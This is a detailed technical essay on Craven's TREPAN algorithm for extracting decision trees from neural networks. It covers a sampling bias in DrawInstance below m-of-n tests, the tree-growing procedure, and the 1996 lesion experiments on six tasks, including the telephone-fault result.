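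DrawInstance never revises a choice, so it could fail to satisfy all the tests on a path if several m-of-n tests shared features. Suppose a path requires three things: a or b; not-a or c; and not-a or not-c. If DrawInstance made a true to satisfy the first test, it would have to make c true for the second, and could not then satisfy the third. The only solution is to make a false and b true. Finding such solutions is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. TREPAN avoids this problem by not letting two m-of-n tests on the same path use the same feature, though a single-feature test and an m-of-n test may still share one.

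In Craven's example, the feature x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the feature x₂ is true or false with equal probability. To reach a particular node, an input must satisfy x₁ > 0.4 and then pass the test 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ = true}.

The first test is a hard constraint, so DrawInstance restricts x₁ to values between 0.4 and 1. Within that range, the probability that x₁ is below 0.6 is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. The probability that x₂ is true is 1/2. These probabilities add up to 5/6, so the routine chooses the first condition with probability (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 and the second with probability (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5. In Craven's run it chooses x₂ = true. That is enough to pass the test, so it draws x₁ from anywhere in the restricted range and gets 0.65. The resulting query is x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = true.

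### A bias in the draws

Craven states that this procedure draws inputs from the joint distribution of the features, given that they satisfy the constraints. The following calculation, which is not Craven's, uses only the numbers in his example and contradicts this claim.

An input that reaches the node can meet both conditions, only the first or only the second. If DrawInstance chooses x₁ < 0.6, which happens with probability 2/5, x₂ is still free and is true half the time. If it chooses x₂ = true, with probability 3/5, x₁ is still free within its range and is below 0.6 a third of the time. This gives

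- both conditions: (2/5)(1/2) + (3/5)(1/3) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4
- only x₁ < 0.6: (2/5)(1/2) = 0.2
- only x₂ = true: (3/5)(2/3) = 0.4

Among all inputs with x₁ > 0.4, both conditions hold for (1/3)(1/2) = 1/6, only the first for another 1/6, and only the second for (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3. These add up to 2/3, so dividing each by 2/3 gives the correct proportions among inputs that pass the test.

| Conditions that hold | Share of DrawInstance's inputs | Correct share |
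|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Only x₁ < 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Only x₂ = true | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For a 1-of-2 test, DrawInstance generates too many inputs that meet both conditions because it can produce them in two ways, by choosing either condition and meeting the other by chance. For any 1-of-n test, it overweights each input in proportion to the number of conditions the input meets.

The same effect is well known in the approximate counting of solutions to logical formulas. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) covers formulas of several clauses, at least one of which must hold. Like earlier efficient methods, which go back to Richard Karp and Michael Luby in 1983, its algorithm picks a clause in proportion to its probability, makes it true and draws the remaining variables freely. DrawInstance does the same for a 1-of-n test.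 The counting methods, however, correct for the overlap. If L is the number of clauses that a draw satisfies, the probability that the formula holds is the sum of the clause probabilities multiplied by the average of 1/L. In Craven's example, the average of 1/L is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 5/6 gives the correct 2/3.

A similar correction would fix the draws themselves. In *Homework 11*, for a course at MIT, Karger (2002) asks students to prove that keeping each draw with probability 1/L, and otherwise drawing again, makes all solutions equally likely. In Craven's example, this means discarding half of the inputs that meet both conditions. The shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and dividing by their total of 0.8 gives the correct 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

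For larger values of m, the bias is similar but the correction is more complicated. In a 2-of-3 test whose conditions are independent and each hold half the time, DrawInstance makes two conditions true and leaves the third to chance, so all three hold in 50% of its draws. The correct share is 25%, because only one of the four equally likely combinations that pass the test has all three. If the conditions have unequal probabilities, choosing them one at a time also favours some pairs over others, so a correction based only on the number of conditions met no longer works.

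There are exact alternatives for any m-of-n test. The simplest is to draw all the features from their restricted distributions and discard inputs that fail the test, but this can be slow. In a DNA task where each letter has a probability of 1/4, only 0.46% of random sequences would pass a 5-of-6 test on six different positions, so each usable query would take about 216 attempts. A faster method relies on the independence of the features in TREPAN's model. It calculates the probability that the test has the required outcome, then settles the conditions in order, each with its correct probability given that outcome and the earlier conditions. In Craven's example, x₁ should be below 0.6 with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. If it is, x₂ is drawn as usual; otherwise, x₂ must be true. This produces inputs in the correct proportions without discarding any.

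Local models can make the bias worse. The thesis describes a local model as an estimate of the distribution at the node, which suggests that it covers every feature, including those in m-of-n tests higher in the tree. If so, TREPAN accounts for such a test twice. In Craven's example, x₁ is below 0.6 in 50% of the inputs that correctly reach the node, and x₂ is true in 75%. These figures already reflect the test. If DrawInstance starts from them and enforces the test again, it still chooses between the conditions with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, but both conditions now hold in (2/5)(3/4) + (3/5)(1/2) = 60% of its draws, compared with the correct 25%. Single-feature tests do not cause this problem, because applying a restriction such as age above 60 a second time changes nothing.

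This analysis covers the procedure as printed, and the program may differ from it. The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2000) made TREPAN's source code available for Unix and Windows. The bias also affects only some nodes. It does not arise if the path to a node contains only single-feature tests, or if a branch fixes the outcome of every condition, as when an input fails a 1-of-n test.

The labels are still right where the bias occurs, since the network classifies every query, but the bias changes how much weight TREPAN gives to different kinds of input when it chooses a test, labels a leaf or estimates fidelity. For example, suppose a node lies below a 2-of-4 test whose conditions are independent and each hold half the time, and the network predicts "healthy" when exactly two hold and "disease" when three or four do. Of the 11 combinations that pass the test, six have exactly two true conditions,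 so "healthy" is correct for 54.5% of the inputs that reach the node. But DrawInstance makes two conditions true and leaves the others to chance, so both of the others are false in only 25% of its draws. Unless the node had enough training examples to offset this, "disease" would appear to be the clear majority. If the tree had no room for another test there, TREPAN would label the leaf "disease", which is the wrong label for more than half the inputs that reach it.

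## How TREPAN grows a tree from the queried data

Once TREPAN can supply any node with labelled inputs, it grows its tree much as C4.5 does. But the tree has to stay small enough to read, so TREPAN must also decide where its few tests will most improve the tree's fidelity to the network.

### The main loop

In Craven's thesis, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Have the network classify every training example, and use its answers in place of the true classes.
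2. Create the root. Fit the input model, add query instances until the root has the minimum sample, label the root with the most common class, and put it in a queue.
3. Take the node with the highest priority from the queue.
4. Choose a test for it, using its training examples and query instances together.
5. Create a child for each outcome of the test. Pass down the training examples that have this outcome, and add the outcome to the constraints that the child's query instances must satisfy.
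6. Choose an input model for each child, top up its sample with new query instances, and label it with the most common class.
7. Put the child in the queue unless its sample suggests that the network gives every input there the same class.
8. Return to step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

TREPAN labels each node with the most common class in its sample, so the node's estimated fidelity is that class's share of the sample. A large sample makes this estimate stable. If the network predicts two classes equally often, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 inputs, compared with about 18 points with eight patients. At the lower nodes, however, the estimate mostly describes fidelity on synthetic inputs.

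### Which node to expand next

C4.5 can expand its nodes in any order and get the same tree, because it decides whether to split a node by looking only at that node. With a limit on the number of tests, the order matters. TREPAN expands the node N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where *reach* is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N. TREPAN calculates reach by multiplying the shares that follow each branch on the way down. If half of the inputs go left at the root and 80% of those go left again, the node they arrive at has a reach of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

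Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 95% of the inputs at this node. Then f = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020. Another node has a reach of 0.08 but a fidelity of 60%, so f = 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032. TREPAN expands the second node first because its f is larger. The value of f is the share of all inputs that reach a node and on which the tree and the network disagree, so a subtree at the second node could raise the tree's overall fidelity by at most 3.2 percentage points. The actual gain may be much smaller, since f doesn't take into account whether any test would remove the disagreement.

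Errors in the input model carry over into this ranking. In the invented clinic, about 4.3% of the synthetic male patients were pregnant. If TREPAN tested for pregnancy on the male branch, the node for pregnant men would have an estimated reach of about 0.022 and, with a fidelity of 55%, an f of 0.0097. It would rank above a node with an f of 0.008, which 10% of real patients reach and where fidelity is 92%.

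### Searching for an m-of-n test

TREPAN bases its tests on those of ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani published in 1991. The search for a test starts from a seed, the single condition with the highest information gain. A condition can be a value of a discrete feature ("colour is red") or a threshold on a continuous one.

Craven's text and pseudocode differ on where the thresholds come from. In the text, TREPAN sorts the values in the training examples that reach the node and considers the midpoint between two neighbouring values if their classes differ. Eight patients would then give at most seven thresholds for cholesterol, however many queries TREPAN drew. The queries would help it compare thresholds but not find new ones, and a node reached by no training examples could not have a threshold test. The pseudocode instead passes both the training examples and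 the query instances to the routine that lists candidate thresholds, which would allow thousands of them.

Two operators extend the seed:

- Add a condition and keep m the same. This turns 2-of-{a, b} into 2-of-{a, b, c}, which is easier to pass.
- Add a condition and raise m by one. This turns 2-of-{a, b} into 3-of-{a, b, c}, which is harder to pass.

Suppose a network answers "yes" when at least two of three independent features are true, and each is true half the time. The seed test "a" gives an information gain of 0.189 bits. Adding b and raising m gives "a and b", which gains 0.311 bits. Adding c with m unchanged gives 2-of-{a, b, c}, which separates the classes perfectly and gains the full 1 bit. A tree of single-feature tests would need five internal nodes to separate them perfectly.

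ID2-of-3 keeps only the best test at each step. TREPAN keeps the best two, a method called beam search with a width of two. Craven justifies this with the example of a network that answers "yes" when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are false. The seeds "x₁ is true" and "x₁ is false" have the same gain, and he states that a search that started from "x₁ is true" would miss the right test, 2-of-{¬x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃}. But that search can reach 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃}, which divides the inputs identically, with the branches swapped.

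A wider beam can still help when two features have similar gains, but Craven's evidence for it is weak. He tried both widths in ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns from the true classes and uses no queries. Keeping only one test lowered accuracy on held-out data in five of six tasks, but none of the drops was statistically significant. In the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, it raised accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 62.4%.

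The search can also add conditions that barely matter. To limit this, TREPAN keeps an extension only if the extended test divides the sample significantly differently from the previous one, according to a chi-squared test at the 0.05 level. When Craven removed this check from ID2-of-3+, the trees for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes grew from 14.5 conditions to 46.9 on average, and accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.5%.

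The check becomes less strict as the sample grows. Craven does not give its formula, but if it is the same as the one for comparing input models, and a test splits the sample about evenly, a new condition would have to move about 29 of 273 inputs (10.5%) to the other branch. With 10,000 inputs, it would have to move only about 173 (1.7%). A larger sample therefore allows TREPAN to add finer conditions, which may make the tree more faithful but also harder to read. Craven's trees for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) had about nine conditions per test.

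TREPAN also simplifies tests. If a test lists both x₃ and its opposite, exactly one of them always holds, so 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₃} becomes 1-of-{x₁, x₂}. After the search, TREPAN checks each condition once and drops it if doing so doesn't reduce the information gain, either keeping m the same or lowering it by one.

The ban on using a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path also makes the tree easier to read, but it restricts the search. If the root's test uses five of the 13 heart-disease features, the m-of-n tests below it can use only the other eight, although single-feature tests can still use any of the 13.

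### When a node looks pure

If every input in a node's sample has the same class, TREPAN has to decide whether the sample is large enough to make the node a permanent leaf. Craven requires confidence that the share of the most common class is at least 1 − ε. For an observed share p among n inputs, he uses the lower confidence bound

[p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, the significance level. When p = 1, the square root equals z/(2n), so the last two terms in the numerator cancel and the bound becomes

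1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²)

Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for n gives the required number of agreeing inputs:

m_L = z²(1 − ε)/ε

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, z is 2.326 and m_L is 5.41 × 19, or about 103. If TREPAN has fewer inputs than this at a node, it draws more until it reaches m_L or finds one with a different class. If it finds one with a different class, the node stays in the queue.

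The formula is an approximation. If 5% of the inputs at a node belonged to another class, the chance of drawing 103 inputs and getting none from that class would be 0.95¹⁰³, or 0.5%, which is below the intended 1%. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and the significance level to 0.05, which requires 52 inputs. The chance of missing the other class is then 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, slightly above the intended 5%.

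In the thesis version, TREPAN tops up each child to 10,000 inputs before checking whether it is pure, so a node becomes a leaf only if all 10,000 have the same class label. In the conference paper's pseudocode, the purity check comes before the sampling for a test, so whether a node becomes a leaf can depend on a small sample. *TREPAN Implementation in Python*, a version on GitHub, replaces the purity rule with a fixed cutoff for the share of the most common class, regardless of sample size.

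TREPAN judges purity mostly on queries drawn from the input model. Suppose that two symptoms each occur in 10% of the patients at a node, always together, and that the network predicts disease only when both are present, so it predicts disease for 10% of these patients. An input model that draws the symptoms independently produces both in only 1% of its queries. With 103 queries, there is a 36% chance that none has both symptoms, and TREPAN could then label the node "healthy" and never return to it. With 10,000 queries, some would almost certainly have both symptoms, but TREPAN would estimate the node's fidelity at 99% instead of 90%. The node's f would then be a tenth of what it should be, and the tree might reach its size limit before TREPAN expanded the node.

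### Choosing the final tree

In practice, the size of the tree depends mainly on other rules. The user sets a maximum number of internal nodes. TREPAN adds one test at a time, so it produces a series of trees, each of which extends the one before. Craven set aside 10% of the training examples for validation and had TREPAN return the tree that agreed with the network on the most validation examples.

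In this step, TREPAN judges the tree on real inputs alone. If a poor input model leads it to add useless tests, it can use the validation set to select an earlier tree, but it cannot replace a bad test near the root. The fidelity measurement is also imprecise when the data set is small. A tenth of the 273 heart patients is about 27, so one patient changes the measured fidelity by 3.7 percentage points. In five of Craven's six classification tasks, the final trees had between 9 and 12 internal nodes on average, well below the limit of 31. In the sixth, NETtalk, which involves predicting the stresses in English words, the trees averaged 26, and Craven concluded that the limit had been too low.

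Finally, TREPAN replaces any subtree whose leaves all give the same class with a single leaf. Such subtrees arise because a test can gain information without changing the predicted class. For example, a node where 70% of inputs are "healthy" might split evenly into one child with 85% and another with 55%. The test gains 0.080 bits, but both children are still labelled "healthy". Removing the test makes the tree shorter and leaves its fidelity unchanged.

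C4.5 prunes trees instead of stopping their growth early, partly because a test that achieves little by itself may make a later test useful. The standard example is a network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features, a and b, is true. If each is true half the time, testing either one alone gives no information gain. Craven found that TREPAN did not seem to have this problem, and suggested that m-of-n tests were one reason. In this example, 1-of-{a, b} gains 0.311 bits, so the search would find it if a chance difference in the sample made either feature the seed. TREPAN also keeps adding tests up to the size limit, even if fidelity temporarily stops rising.

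### The cost of a greedy search

Let s be the number of inputs in a node's sample, k the number of features and v the largest number of values that a discrete feature can take. Craven's bound on the cost of expanding a node comes from multiplying three quantities:

- Evaluating an m-of-n test takes on the order of skv steps, since the test can have up to kv conditions and TREPAN applies it to s inputs.
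- Each round of the search considers on the order of sk extensions, since a continuous feature can have up to s thresholds.
- The search can last for on the order of kv rounds.

The product, s²k³v², is a worst-case bound. Drawing the queries takes less time than this if the tree's depth does not exceed the number of features. Raising the minimum sample from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the bound by 100, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. The chi-squared check usually ends the search much sooner than the worst case. The bound assumes that a query takes constant time, which is reasonable for a small network of the 1990s.

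TREPAN runs in polynomial time because it is greedy, picking each test without considering the tests that might follow. It is therefore not guaranteed to find the most faithful tree of a given size. Craven discussed an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues that finds the best tree of a fixed depth for a given sample, but its running time grows exponentially with the depth. For five levels, 13 features and 10,000 inputs, their bound exceeds 10²¹ steps.

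A much better algorithm for the general problem is unlikely to exist. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved that, for functions that a small decision tree can represent exactly, finding a tree of the same size within a certain fixed error is NP-hard, even for a learner that can query the function on any input. This holds even if the learner has a complete description of the function and of the input distribution, so access to a network's weights would not remove the difficulty. The result depends on allowing any input distribution. For uniformly distributed inputs, Koch and colleagues cite a query algorithm that runs in almost polynomial time.

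A guarantee about the fidelity of a finished tree is easier to obtain. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) presented TREPAC, a tree extractor that also uses a queue and a size limit but draws all its inputs before it starts. They calculated that 277 inputs are enough for trees with three internal nodes and 22 yes-or-no features. If such a tree disagrees with the model on at most 10 of those inputs, its fidelity on new inputs from the same distribution is at least 80%, with 90% confidence. They tested the method on language models that filled in "he" or "she" in sentences about people's occupations. Their template allowed only 360 sentences, few enough to query them all, so they did not need the guarantee.

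To preserve its guarantee, TREPAC does not draw new inputs at each node, so its lower nodes again run short of data. Ozaki and colleagues considered TREPAN's sampling at each node promising in practice but left it for future work, because drawing inputs to satisfy a node's constraints changes the distribution that the guarantee assumes.

### Two published versions

The conference paper and the thesis describe noticeably different algorithms:

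| | Conference paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sample at a node | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Maximum internal nodes | 15 | 31 |
| Score for tests | Gain ratio | Information gain |
| Search for m-of-n tests | Best test only | Best two tests |
| Chi-squared check on new conditions | Not described | 0.05 level |
| Significance level for purity | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Validation set | Not described | 10% of training examples |
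| Final pruning | Not described | Merges leaves with the same class |

Gain ratio divides a test's information gain by the entropy of the branch sizes, to offset information gain's bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven dropped gain ratio because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes. With such tests, gain ratio is biased towards uneven splits. The divisor is 1 for an even split but 0.081 for one that sends 1% of inputs down one branch, so the uneven split can score higher with about a twelfth of the information gain.

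Four tasks appear in both publications, and the networks have the same accuracy in each. Fidelity on held-out data was higher in the thesis for all four, but the trees also had more conditions:

| Task | Fidelity, paper | Fidelity, thesis | Conditions per tree, paper | Conditions per tree, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 23.8 | 105.5 |
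| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 20.8 | 29.7 |

The tenfold increase in the minimum sample may have contributed to these gains, but the larger trees, the new search or the validation set may have too. To measure the value of the queries, an experiment would have to change only the queries and compare trees of the same size.

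## Tests of the queries and the input model, 1996

In their conference paper, Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with programs that learn trees directly from the training data, but they did not test the queries separately. In his thesis, Craven extended the comparison to six classification tasks. He also ran experiments in which he turned off the synthetic inputs, or changed how TREPAN draws them, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

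### The six tasks

| Task | Examples | Discrete features | Continuous features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 0 | 2 |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 0 | 2 |

Each NETtalk example is a window of seven letters from an English word, and the network predicts the stress on the middle letter. A dash fills any position beyond the end of the word. The telephone task is to diagnose faults in the local loop, which connects the phone company's central office to the customer.

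Craven used ten-fold cross-validation for every task except the protein-coding task, which had four folds. For that task, he put sequences from the same or similar genes in the same fold so that a test sequence never had a close relative in the training data.

In five tasks, TREPAN copied a single network with at most one hidden layer and up to 40 hidden units. In the telephone task, it copied an ensemble of 20 networks, whose initial structure and weights came from the rules of an existing expert system. These ensembles had an average of 10,839 weights and biases. *Using neural networks to automatically refine expert system knowledge bases* (Opitz, Craven and Shavlik, 1997) reports that, on telephone data from the company NYNEX, networks were more accurate than decision trees and ensembles of this kind were the most accurate.

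Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks beat decision trees, since there is little reason to extract a tree from a network when an ordinary tree learner does as well. His results on held-out data were:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
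| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both tree learners in five of the six tasks. The advantage over both was statistically significant in three: heart disease, telephone faults and protein-coding DNA. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN, but its trees were also about five times as large:

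| Task | C4.5 nodes | ID2-of-3+ nodes | TREPAN nodes | ID2-of-3+ conditions | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 29.7 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 41.3 | 105.5 |
| Telephone | 35.0 | 215.0 | 9.5 | 475.5 | 26.3 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 137.0 | 26.2 | 258.0 | 68.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 63.3 | 9.0 | 344.3 | 70.5 |

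The table counts internal nodes only. C4.5 uses one condition per node, so its two counts are equal. (For ID2-of-3+ on the telephone task, the thesis gives 109.9 conditions in one place and 475.5 in another. Trees with 215 tests must have at least 215 conditions, so the smaller figure is wrong.)

Fidelity was lowest for promoters and telephone faults, and larger trees did not raise it appreciably in either task. Craven attributed the low fidelity for promoters to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree cannot imitate however many labelled inputs it learns from. The low fidelity for telephone faults had a different cause.

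### Why beating C4.5 is not evidence for the queries

Unlike C4.5, TREPAN learns from the network's outputs instead of the true classes, uses m-of-n tests, adds synthetic inputs, and has a different way of controlling tree size. Any of these differences could account for its higher accuracy. ID2-of-3+ is a closer comparison because it searches for m-of-n tests in the same way, but like C4.5, it learns from the true classes.

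Replacing the original labels with the network's could by itself matter a great deal. Merz, Pazzani and Danyluk (1996), in *Tuning Numeric Parameters to Troubleshoot a Telephone-Network Loop*, worked with 500 fault reports from NYNEX, a smaller collection than Craven's. They showed each report to between two and four experts, who disagreed so often that the reports had 1.84 acceptable diagnoses on average. A tree learner trained directly on such labels will add tests that only fit differences between the experts. A network smooths out some of these differences, so a tree trained on its outputs has more consistent labels, even without synthetic inputs.

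In a separate experiment, Craven tested whether the network's choice of features explained why TREPAN's tree was more accurate than those of other learners. Other researchers had trained the network to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and it used only 20 of the 69 available features. TREPAN's tree correctly predicted the direction of the next day's change 60.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the network, and agreed with the network on about 80% of days. When Craven gave the other learners the same 20 features, C4.5 improved only from 52.8% to 54.6%, and ID2-of-3+ fell from 59.3% to 57.4%. The choice of features therefore does not seem to explain the gap, although the test period had only 216 days and none of the differences in accuracy was significant at the 0.05 level. The labels or the queries could still explain it.

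Accuracy is also a poor substitute for fidelity here, because much of the disagreement between the trees and the networks cancels out when one compares their accuracies. In the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees were only one percentage point less accurate than the networks but disagreed with them on 5.9% of sequences.

The telephone task shows most clearly that the comparison with C4.5 cannot establish whether the synthetic queries help. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both tree learners on this task, but its trees became much more faithful to the ensembles when Craven removed the synthetic inputs.

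### Removing one component at a time

Craven tested TREPAN's components with *lesion experiments*, in which he compared TREPAN with versions that lacked one component or had a simpler one in its place. He grew every tree to a maximum of 31 internal nodes, measured its fidelity on the test data after each new node, and averaged the results over the cross-validation runs. Each experiment therefore produced two curves per task, which show the fidelity of TREPAN and the altered version at each number of nodes.

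Three of the modified versions changed how TREPAN used synthetic inputs. One always used the global input model instead of local ones. Another used no input model and drew its queries uniformly from the whole feature space. The third used no synthetic inputs and learned only from the network's labels for the training examples.

The version without local models did as well as the full algorithm in all six tasks. Craven found this somewhat surprising and concluded that either the local models were no closer to the real distribution or a closer match did not improve the tree. TREPAN may also have seldom adopted a local model, because its test for doing so is strict. Craven did not report how often it adopted one, so the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

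The other two changes had larger effects. The table lists the tasks by the number of training examples in each cross-validation run. It also gives the share of inputs at the root that were synthetic, calculated from that number and the minimum sample of 10,000.

| Task | Training examples | Synthetic share at root | Fidelity with uniform sampling | Fidelity without query instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
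| Heart disease | 273 | 97% | Considerably worse | Clearly worse |
| Voting | 392 | 96% | Not considerably worse | Little difference |
| Promoters | 421 | 96% | Not considerably worse | Clearly worse |
| Telephone | 2,417 | 76% | Considerably worse, the largest drop | Better: over 95%, against 89.3% |
| NETtalk | 4,894 | 51% | Considerably worse | Clearly worse |
| Protein-coding DNA | 15,000 | 0% | Not considerably worse | Little difference |

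Uniform sampling did badly in both tasks with continuous features. Real values of such features tend to cluster in a small part of their range, so a uniform sampler draws most of its queries from outside that part. Craven observed that in the telephone task, uniform sampling led TREPAN to refine the tree in regions where hardly any real cases fall.

NETtalk has no continuous features, but some letters are much more common than others. A uniform sampler produces "q" as often as "e". It also puts a dash directly after the middle letter in 1 of 27 windows, or 3.7%. In the real data, which contain 5,438 letters from 1,000 words, this happens once per word, or in about 18% of windows. For promoters, the difference between the two samplers is probably small, since the data come from the bacterium *E. coli*, in which the four DNA letters are about equally common.

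Without query instances, the heart-disease and promoter trees, before reaching 31 nodes, classified every training example as the network did. Their fidelity on test data often fell as they grew. The queries were meant to prevent this overfitting. On NETtalk, the trees' fidelity kept improving with size but stayed below that of the trees TREPAN grew with queries.

The number of training examples does not predict these outcomes well, since the queries helped on NETtalk, which has over 4,000, but not on voting, which has fewer than 400. The result on protein-coding DNA is easier to explain. TREPAN generates no queries at the root there, and if the root's test splits the examples evenly, only a quarter of the inputs at each child are synthetic. The final trees in this task had nine internal nodes on average, so real examples made up a large part of the inputs used to choose the most important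 tests.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Removing the queries lowered fidelity in three tasks, raised it in one and made little difference in two. This count alone is weak evidence for the queries, because if they had no effect and each of the four visible differences were equally likely to go either way, at least three would favour the queries 31% of the time. The case for the queries therefore depends on the size of the differences within each task. These are hard to judge because the thesis gives the results as curves, with hardly any exact figures and no significance tests. Craven did test the significance of the differences in accuracy between TREPAN and the other learners.

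The curves compare trees with the same number of nodes, but those trees may have different numbers of conditions. Larger samples let finer conditions pass TREPAN's chi-squared check, so the trees grown with queries could have longer tests. With only 421 training examples, the promoter trees would have been unlikely to reach nine conditions per test. Some of the gain in fidelity may therefore have come from longer tests, which are harder to read.

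The comparison is also a little unfair to the version without queries at large tree sizes. When fidelity falls as a tree grows, a user with a validation set would stop growing the tree early and avoid most of the loss. It is more relevant to compare the best points on the two curves.

Craven ran all these experiments on his own algorithm. Four of the six data sets have fewer than 3,000 examples, and he chose all six because networks did well on them. He measured fidelity only on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, except in an elevator-control task, where he varied the passenger traffic. The telephone data are proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment with the most unexpected result.

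Some later comparisons with TREPAN do not test the queries either. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method for extracting rule lists and compares it with a simple version of TREPAN that learns only from the network's training data. This baseline resembles Craven's version without query instances, so the comparison does not measure how well the full algorithm performs.

Craven ran two further lesion experiments on the tree itself. When he allowed only single-feature tests, fidelity at a given number of nodes fell in most tasks. For promoters, a tree with a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees of single-feature tests, though he pointed out that one such test can contain many conditions. When he had TREPAN add a whole level of the tree at a time instead of expanding the most promising node first, the fidelity curves barely changed. The main benefit of expanding the most promising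 node first is that users can choose the size of the tree more precisely.

### The telephone result

Without synthetic inputs, the trees extracted for the telephone data disagreed with the ensembles on less than 5% of test cases, compared with 10.7% for the full algorithm. Craven attributed the difference to the input model. TREPAN draws each feature separately, but the telephone data have many known dependencies between features.

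He did not list the dependencies, but Merz and colleagues describe the kind of measurements involved. An automatic test records AC and DC voltages and resistances between pairs of wires. The DC voltage between a telephone line's two wires is the difference between their voltages relative to the ground, so if a test records all three, any two determine the third. Values drawn independently would almost always violate this relationship. A fault such as a damp cable could also change several resistances at once, but TREPAN would generate cases in which only one had changed.

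The problem grows quickly with the number of dependencies. Suppose the features include k pairs of yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time, and the two features in a pair are always equal in real data. A model that knows only the marginal distributions makes a given pair equal with probability 1/2, so it gets all k pairs right with probability 2⁻ᵏ:

| Pairs of equal features | Synthetic inputs that respect every equality |
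|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

This model reproduces every marginal distribution exactly, but with five pairs about 97% of the synthetic inputs could never occur. The network still classifies these inputs, but its training did not constrain how, so its answers may follow a pattern unrelated to its behaviour on real cases.

An extreme, invented example shows how this can ruin a tree. Suppose there are five such pairs and two more yes-or-no features, c and d, each independent of everything else and "yes" half the time. The network's answer equals c on possible inputs and d on impossible ones. At the root, TREPAN has 2,417 training examples and 7,583 synthetic inputs, as in the telephone task. About 237 of the synthetic inputs satisfy all five equalities, so the sample contains about 2,654 possible inputs and 7,346 impossible ones.

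A test of d matches the network on all the impossible inputs and half of the possible ones, or 8,673 out of 10,000. A test of c matches it on 6,327. TREPAN would therefore test d, and its tree would agree with the network on 50% of real cases. Adding a test of c below it would not help, because where d is "yes" and c is "no", most of the sample is still impossible inputs that the network labels "yes". The leaf would therefore be labeled "yes", although the network labels every real case there "no". The version without query instances would test c first and match the network on every real case.

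Craven's explanation fits the results for uniform sampling. In the telephone task, fidelity was lowest with uniform queries, which reflect neither the marginal distributions nor the dependencies. It was higher with TREPAN's usual queries, which roughly match the marginal distributions, and highest with real examples alone. But Craven did not try a better input model on these data, so he never tested the explanation directly. The bias that DrawInstance introduces below m-of-n tests could also have contributed, although it would affect the other tasks too.

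There is also some evidence that dependencies in telephone data need not cause trouble. Pazzani (1995), in *An iterative improvement approach for the discretization of numeric attributes*, found that correcting for dependent features did not make a naive Bayes classifier more accurate on the 500 NYNEX reports. A major cause of its errors was the assumption that voltages and resistances follow a normal distribution within each class, which TREPAN's kernel density estimates do not make. However, a naive Bayes classifier can get its probabilities badly wrong and still rank the right class first. TREPAN learns from the network's labels for the impossible combinations, so ignoring dependencies could harm it more.

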